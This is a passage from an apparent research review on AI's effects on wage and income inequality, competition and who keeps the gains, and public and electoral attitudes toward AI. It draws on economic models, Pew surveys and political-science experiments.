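Both of these models can hide large differences between people in the same occupation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) starts from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks. One kind of task takes up more than half of the working time in only 2% of American occupations. When AI takes over a task, people spend more time on their other tasks, so they gain or lose depending on how good they are at those.

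Suppose clerks spend half their time on records and half on customers, and earn the average of what their time is worth on each task. Then AI takes over the records.

| Worker | Value of an hour on records | Value of an hour with customers | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who is best at records | $30 | $18 | $24 | $20, in another job |
| Clerk who is best with customers | $18 | $30 | $24 | $30 |
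| Waiter who is good with customers | $7 | $29 | $20 | $29, as a clerk |

The two clerks earned the same and had the same exposure to AI, but one gains $6 an hour, while the other leaves and loses $4. The waiter, who would have earned $18 as a clerk before AI, gains the most. Average pay among clerks rises from $24 to $29.50, so researchers who looked only at average pay by occupation would conclude that AI had been good for clerks.

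Freund and Mann find the same pattern when they estimate Americans' skills from their job histories and simulate automation by language models. Workers who specialise in processing information leave office jobs and lose pay. Those good with customers or at coordination stay and gain, and people who move into the transformed jobs gain the most. The simulation holds the price of each occupation's output constant. If many waiters became clerks, clerks' pay would probably fall, so the simulated gains are probably too large.

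*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) shows that pay can become more unequal even if AI never replaces anyone. In one of its models, only people with AI expertise can use the tools, and better tools widen pay gaps. Training more people in AI raises output and limits the widening. In another model, AI changes which tasks each person can do, and people choose tasks based on pay. Output is lower when too few people do an essential task, and pay inequality grows when people crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A better tool can ease a shortage of people doing an essential task without reducing crowding elsewhere, so output can rise without pay becoming more equal.

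The four models make different assumptions about what AI does, and each leaves something out.

| Model | Gap in pay it examines | What AI does in the model | Effect on the gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Between occupations | Speeds up work and lowers entry requirements | Widens by 9% | Firms replacing workers with AI |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Within and between occupations | Speeds up, takes over and simplifies tasks | Narrows by 24% | Unemployment |
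| Freund and Mann | Mainly within occupations | Takes over some tasks | Depends on each worker's strengths | Changes in prices |
| Agrawal, McHale and Oettl | Between workers with different skills | Helps workers without replacing them | Depends on training and on crowding | Automation |

Hosseini and Lichtinger left out replacement because its effect on inequality ranged from a large increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check against data. The models group people by skill, task or occupation instead of rank, so hiring data are a better guide to the gap between juniors and seniors. The models also compare only wages, so they leave out the income of company owners.

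### Can pay become more equal while income becomes less equal?

Wages are only part of income. Profits, dividends and rent go to owners of capital, and few households own much. Suppose a company has five juniors, five seniors and one owner, and AI raises its output by 20%. Seniors lose a little pay because juniors can now do more of their work.

| | Before AI | With AI, at the same prices | With AI, after competitors force a price cut |
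|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of each junior | $40,000 | $46,000 | $46,000 |
| Pay of each senior | $80,000 | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Owner's profit | $200,000 | $340,000 | $200,000 |
| Customers' saving | none | none | $140,000 |

Seniors used to earn twice as much as juniors and now earn 1.7 times as much, so pay is more equal. But if prices stay the same, the owner's income rises from five times a junior's to more than seven times, and workers' share of revenue falls from 75% to 65%.

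Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects something like this across the economy. Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government and a former economics professor, accepts that AI may narrow pay gaps but argues that income moves from workers to owners whenever AI takes over a task from a person. The article cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Over 20 years, $1 million grows to $2.2 million at 4% a year and to $3.2 million at 6%, while a household with no savings gains nothing from the higher rate.

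In the United States, the top fifth of households received 52% of income in 2024 and the bottom fifth 3%, according to a July 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. Capital income is already more concentrated than wages, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that income from AI services will be even more concentrated, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models.

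Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, link this concentration to narrower performance gaps. In their model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, so a worker's skill matters less and the employer's data, computing power and organisation matter more. A few firms own most of these assets, and their profits grow. Firms pass some of their profit on to staff, so pay gaps grow between people at different firms even as they shrink among colleagues.

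In the model, the two effects almost cancel. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything), rises by 0.005, with a range from −0.015 to +0.026. The rise is partly assumed, because Chen and Meng chose the model's settings to match a rise of that size. When they dropped that target, the coefficient fell by 0.009.

The result also depends on how much profit firms share with workers. At the model's central setting, a firm with 10% higher profits pays wages about 2% higher. Wage inequality rises if firms share more than that and falls if they share much less. If firms share nothing, pay is more equal, but the extra profit goes to shareholders, whose income is left out because the model's coefficient measures only wages. The model therefore understates the kind of inequality that worries Leigh.

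### Will competition pass the gains to customers?

Owners keep the extra profit only if competitors don't force them to cut prices. In the last column of the company example, the price cut returns the owner's profit to $200,000 and saves customers $140,000. The same could happen to AI suppliers. Chen and Meng find that if AI becomes a cheap commodity that firms can use without large assets of their own, its concentrating effect reverses and wage inequality falls. In the opinion essay *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) claim that new models already become commodities within months.

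However, Manidis and Roberts do not conclude that customers will get the gains. They expect lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce things that AI needs to be useful, and point out that the great railway fortunes went to people who never built a locomotive. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026), by Li Jia and Zhang Dandan, identifies some of these scarce things. (The title asks whether "Engels' pause", when wages in early industrial Britain lagged behind output, will happen again.) Copying a trained model costs little, but chips, data centres and power connections take time to build, even for a rich company. While they remain scarce, their owners can charge high prices however many companies offer models.

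According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI companies may also be charging little for now to grow quickly, which would let them raise prices once customers depend on them. Leigh fears that a few suppliers could end up charging the whole economy for access. Factories used to buy their machines, but a bank or law firm that rents AI has to keep paying for it.

New competitors could stop such price rises if they could enter the market easily. In a 2023 speech, Leigh listed five obstacles to entry: expensive chips, private data, services that improve as more people use them, the difficulty of recruiting specialists, and companies that start with open products and later close them. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) adds that a crash could weaken competition further, because the dominant firms could absorb weaker rivals, as happened with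 American railways. Wheeler thinks regulators could prevent this if they act before the crash.

Even when competition lowers prices, the gain goes to whoever buys the service. Cheaper wills would help ordinary families, including those whose wages AI has cut. But many of the services that AI makes cheaper, such as audits, consulting and corporate law, are sold to companies. KPMG, itself an accounting firm, won a 14% cut in the fee for its own audit, and nothing obliged it to pass the saving on to its clients or staff.

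## How does the division of gains affect political support for AI?

Voters can change who gets the gains from AI by backing taxes, training schemes or limits on how firms use it. Political scientists usually start from self-interest, expecting people to back a technology if they stand to gain from it and to ask for protection if they stand to lose. On this view, a consultant who works faster with AI would oppose limits on it, while a translator losing clients to it would want a tax on automation or better unemployment benefits.

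Support for AI may also depend on things other than a person's own prospects. Someone with a safe job may worry about what AI will do to society, which political scientists call a sociotropic concern. People may also judge AI by how much they trust the companies that build it and the governments that regulate those companies, or they may follow their party. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology itself separately predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI. These influences are hard to separate from a person's own prospects, since someone who expects to lose a job to AI may distrust AI companies for that reason.

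### Worry about other people's jobs

Many people who see AI as a threat to jobs in general don't see it as a threat to their own. In a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, 24% said that AI was a direct threat to their career, while 42% said that it threatened the availability or quality of jobs in general, according to *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* by the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany, where a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment but a quarter worried about their own prospects.

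This counts against the simplest self-interest explanation. But people may expect other people's job losses to cost them money too, through higher taxes or fewer customers. They also tend to rate their own position more favourably than the economy's, so some may be underestimating their own risk.

### Do young people use AI most and worry most?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and 3,488 in June. The table combines February figures from Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) with June figures from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

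| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots (February) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily (February) | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Expect AI to be negative for society over 20 years (February) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect AI to be negative for them personally (February) | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June) | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
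| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (June) | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots, though people in their thirties and forties have almost caught up. Young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. But when Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, people over 65, few of whom use chatbots, were the most concerned.

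Young people's opinions have changed most. Among under-30s, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen by 12 points. The share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

Employers were hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs in those years, so self-interest could explain the change. That is a conjecture, because young adults also have complaints about AI that are unrelated to work. Most think it will make creativity and connection with other people rarer.

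The Pew figures are compatible with evidence that people who encounter AI at work like it better. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in four countries, found that those who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs took a more favourable view of its wider impact. The pattern held in seven of the nine main occupation groups. But a group that uses AI more can still dislike it more, even if its users like AI better than its non-users do. Suppose that 42% of young users and 60% of young non-users expect AI to harm society, compared with 20% of users and 40% of non-users over 65. At Pew's rates of chatbot use, 48% of the young and 35% of the over-65s would expect harm, which matches Pew's findings.

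Being exposed to AI also doesn't mean losing out from it, and surveys of workers leave out people who have lost their jobs. Among 1,498 British workers in the same study, support for redistribution was 0.18 standard deviations higher among older people who valued work mainly for its community and feared that AI would replace them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses 14,239 observations, reports that perceived risk predicted people's preferences on regulating AI, while occupation and trust in government did not significantly predict them. Trust in technology companies was more weakly linked to these preferences than perceived risk was.

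### Has AI become a party issue?

Americans' worry about AI has so far depended little on party. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to the Pew figures in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been more worried in earlier years. Democrats use AI somewhat more than Republicans, but this mostly reflects the jobs they do. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least weekly, but the gap disappeared when Bloom and Makridis (2026) held education, industry and occupation constant.

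Beliefs about who wins and loses may divide the parties more. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides in North America. Magistro told Northeastern University that respondents fell into two groups: "complementers", who think AI will improve workers' skills, create jobs, lower prices and raise wages, and "substituters", who think it will replace workers and make the economy worse. The groups differ in their politics and in the policies they want, though party loyalty may shape their beliefs about AI as much as those beliefs shape their politics.

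### What happens when people try AI?

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tests whether using AI changes people's politics, using the British experiment in which older people gained less from ChatGPT. After the three tasks, all 1,041 participants were asked about AI and social policy. Effects in the first six rows of the table are in percentage points, and the rest are in points on the scale.

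| | Without ChatGPT | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot is likely to take my job within five years | 19% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job through weak technological skills | 9% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 |
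| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 |
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (1 to 5) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
| Government should ensure a job for all who want one (1 to 5) | 3.82 | +0.14 (significant at 10%) |
| Government should ensure a decent living for the unemployed (1 to 5) | 4.03 | +0.13 (significant at 10%) |
| Own politics, from left (0) to right (10) | 4.56 | −0.33 |

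Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT liked AI better and felt no less secure in their jobs, but wanted somewhat more protection. The researchers had predicted that users would want more protection because they feared for their jobs and disliked AI. They concluded instead that users expected to gain themselves but worried about people who would not.

They arrived at that explanation after seeing the results and did not test it directly. The effects on views about social policy are also small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Access to ChatGPT raised men's support for helping the unemployed by about 0.3 points and lowered women's by the same amount, which is hard to explain by a general concern for others. The move to the left may partly reflect the order of the questions, since people who had just endorsed left-wing policies may have wanted to seem consistent.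 About two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four-fifths had a degree, so in July 2023 many could reasonably expect to gain from AI. They might answer differently after three years of weaker hiring.

### What happens when people learn about their own risk?

Golin and Rauh tested self-interest more directly in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. They gave a representative sample of American workers information about the probability of job loss in their occupations. The information changed the levels of taxes and government handouts the workers preferred, which supports the self-interest explanation.

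In a later experiment, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. One possible reason is that workers who still have jobs would rather keep them than be compensated for losing them.

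General information about automation has less consistent effects. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that such information made Americans more likely to think firms were justified in automating but did not change their preferences on redistribution. Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific findings on the likely effects of automation, which reduced their worries but changed their demand for policy in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. Opposite responses like these can cancel out, so an average effect of zero doesn't prove that people ignore their own interests.

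### Do people care who gets the gain?

In experiments that describe how a firm's gain will be divided, people respond most to the share that goes to customers. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) had about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a firm introducing a computer-based technology to raise productivity. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. A second read that there would be some job gains, some job losses and possibly lower prices. A third saw randomly varied figures for prices, jobs and pay.

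People who read about benefits as well as costs thought the firm's decision to automate was fairer, and a vague description had a larger effect than figures. Among those who saw figures, a price cut of 20% or 50% did most to make automation seem fair. Job losses and pay cuts made it seem less fair, but pay rises made no clear difference. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues later surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians about generative AI in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Respondents gave prices at least as much weight as jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, American Democrats most strongly.

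If people react the same way outside an experiment, a firm that cuts prices may gain more public acceptance than one that raises pay. But these participants judged the firm from outside, as its customers might, and its own staff would probably care more about wages. Price cuts of 20% to 50% are also larger than the one KPMG got on its audit.

A decision that seems fairer doesn't necessarily change what people want the government to do. In the 2024 experiment, the three groups did not differ in the policies they supported. All three liked retraining best and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least.

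### Political speeches and petitions

Politicians could try to win support by appealing to these opinions, but Battiston and colleagues found that raising the subject may not help them. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition.

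The other participants each read one of three fictitious political statements on automation and AI, assigned at random. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. The statements had the most effect on people whose existing beliefs they contradicted, so they brought opinions closer together.

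Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said little about AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilise their own side. The experiment predates the recent rise in concern among young Americans, so politicians may find a more responsive audience now.

### Can evidence about robots predict how AI will affect voting?

Research on earlier automation suggests that workers who lose from it turn against the political establishment. Magistro and colleagues (2024) review studies that associate the risk of losing one's job to automation with votes for both the left and the populist right. By contrast, Gallego and colleagues found that British workers who benefited from new technology between 1997 and 2017, those with mid-level or high education, became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. Schöll and Kurer found that German regions that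 adopted more robots or computer technology lost routine and manufacturing jobs but gained service jobs, whose holders tended to support mainstream parties.

AI could reverse who gains and who loses from automation, because it can do the work of the graduates who benefited last time. Graduates tend to hold progressive views on social questions, so angry graduates may be less willing than factory workers to join the populist right. They also live in different places from factory workers. According to Brookings, an American think tank, 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, including those containing Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle. We therefore cannot safely predict that AI will increase support for the radical right, as robots did.

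Early evidence from Europe is contradictory. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Western Europeans in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. This is consistent with self-interest if such workers expect to gain from AI. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and finds more support for the radical right in exposed occupations. Its survey data date from before ChatGPT's release, and it measures exposure by comparing patents with occupational tasks, so it may capture an earlier kind of AI. Both results are associations, so something else about these occupations could explain them.

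In the United States, AI hiring is linked to a higher Democratic vote share. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, 2025) compared counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They found that when AI tightened the local job market by one standard deviation, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about five points in Republican-leaning areas, which the researchers attribute mainly to moderate voters rewarding the party in office for a better local economy. It was about two points in Democratic strongholds, which they attribute to AI jobs attracting more graduates.

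These effects look too large for jobs alone to produce. The increase corresponds to a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI, so AI hiring may partly be a proxy for other advantages of growing, well-educated places. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for several other factors, including robot use, import competition and the pandemic. The Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, so a single comparison can't show whether AI hiring helps the left or the party in power. The study measures jobs that AI creates, so it can't show how people vote after losing a job.

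### Who has organised?

In the three-country experiment, almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did so when given a link to a real one. Of those who signed, 52% chose a petition to both promote AI and protect workers, 36% chose one only to protect workers, and 12% chose one only to promote AI.

Unions already have members, funds and the power to strike. Video-game performers went on strike to win their contract on digital replicas. Golin and Rauh found that workers who feared automation were more likely to intend to join a union, but this is a correlation, and workers who intend to join may not do so. Professional bodies may instead try to keep the licensing rules that protect their members from new competitors. Employers have less need to organise, because they already decide whom to hire and how to share the gain. The claims about professional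 bodies and employers are inferred from their incentives, not from evidence of what they have done.

Campaign groups have tried to show politicians that AI is an issue that can win votes. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports on a 2026 poll of working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. The least popular policy, an unemployment fund paid for by taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69% support. A spokesperson told The New Republic that neither party was responding adequately. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that most Americans wanted strong regulation and would vote against candidates over the issue. Both groups campaign on AI policy, and people can support a proposal in a poll without giving anything up.

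Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment are in place. Data centres are easier to see and oppose than a company's decision not to advertise a job.

### Why might people who are never hired stay quiet?

Suppose a firm usually hires 100 graduates from 2,000 applicants. If it hires all 100 and dismisses 50 a year later, those 50 know what they lost and who took it away. They can talk to one another, a union or a journalist. If the firm hires only 50, it rejects 1,950 people instead of 1,900. Each applicant's chance falls from 5% to 2.5%, but nobody can tell which 50 would have got the jobs.

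The people who lose out in this way have no employer to bargain with and no colleagues to organise with. Many also find jobs less exposed to AI. A graduate who ends up in a worse job could blame the economy, the university or bad luck.

This explanation is a conjecture, and the history of automation gives reason to doubt that such losses go without a political response for long. Kurer and Gallego found that routine jobs declined mainly because more people left them and fewer entered, and less because of layoffs. Yet other studies link the risk of automation to anti-establishment voting. People may not know which job they would have had, but they can notice that a whole line of work is closing. Young Americans' growing concern about AI and jobs suggests that some already have.

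The best test so far found only slight political effects. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) used a British panel survey to follow people who were students before December 2022, and compared fields of study that lead to jobs more and less exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, each extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with a rise in support for redistribution of between 0.004 and 0.026 points on a five-point scale, depending on the measure of exposure. Only one of the three estimates was significant at the 5% level. Exposure raised support for Labour by one percentage point on one measure, had no clear effect on the other two, and did not affect support for the right-wing party Reform UK. The data end in 2024, when many of these students had barely begun to look for work.
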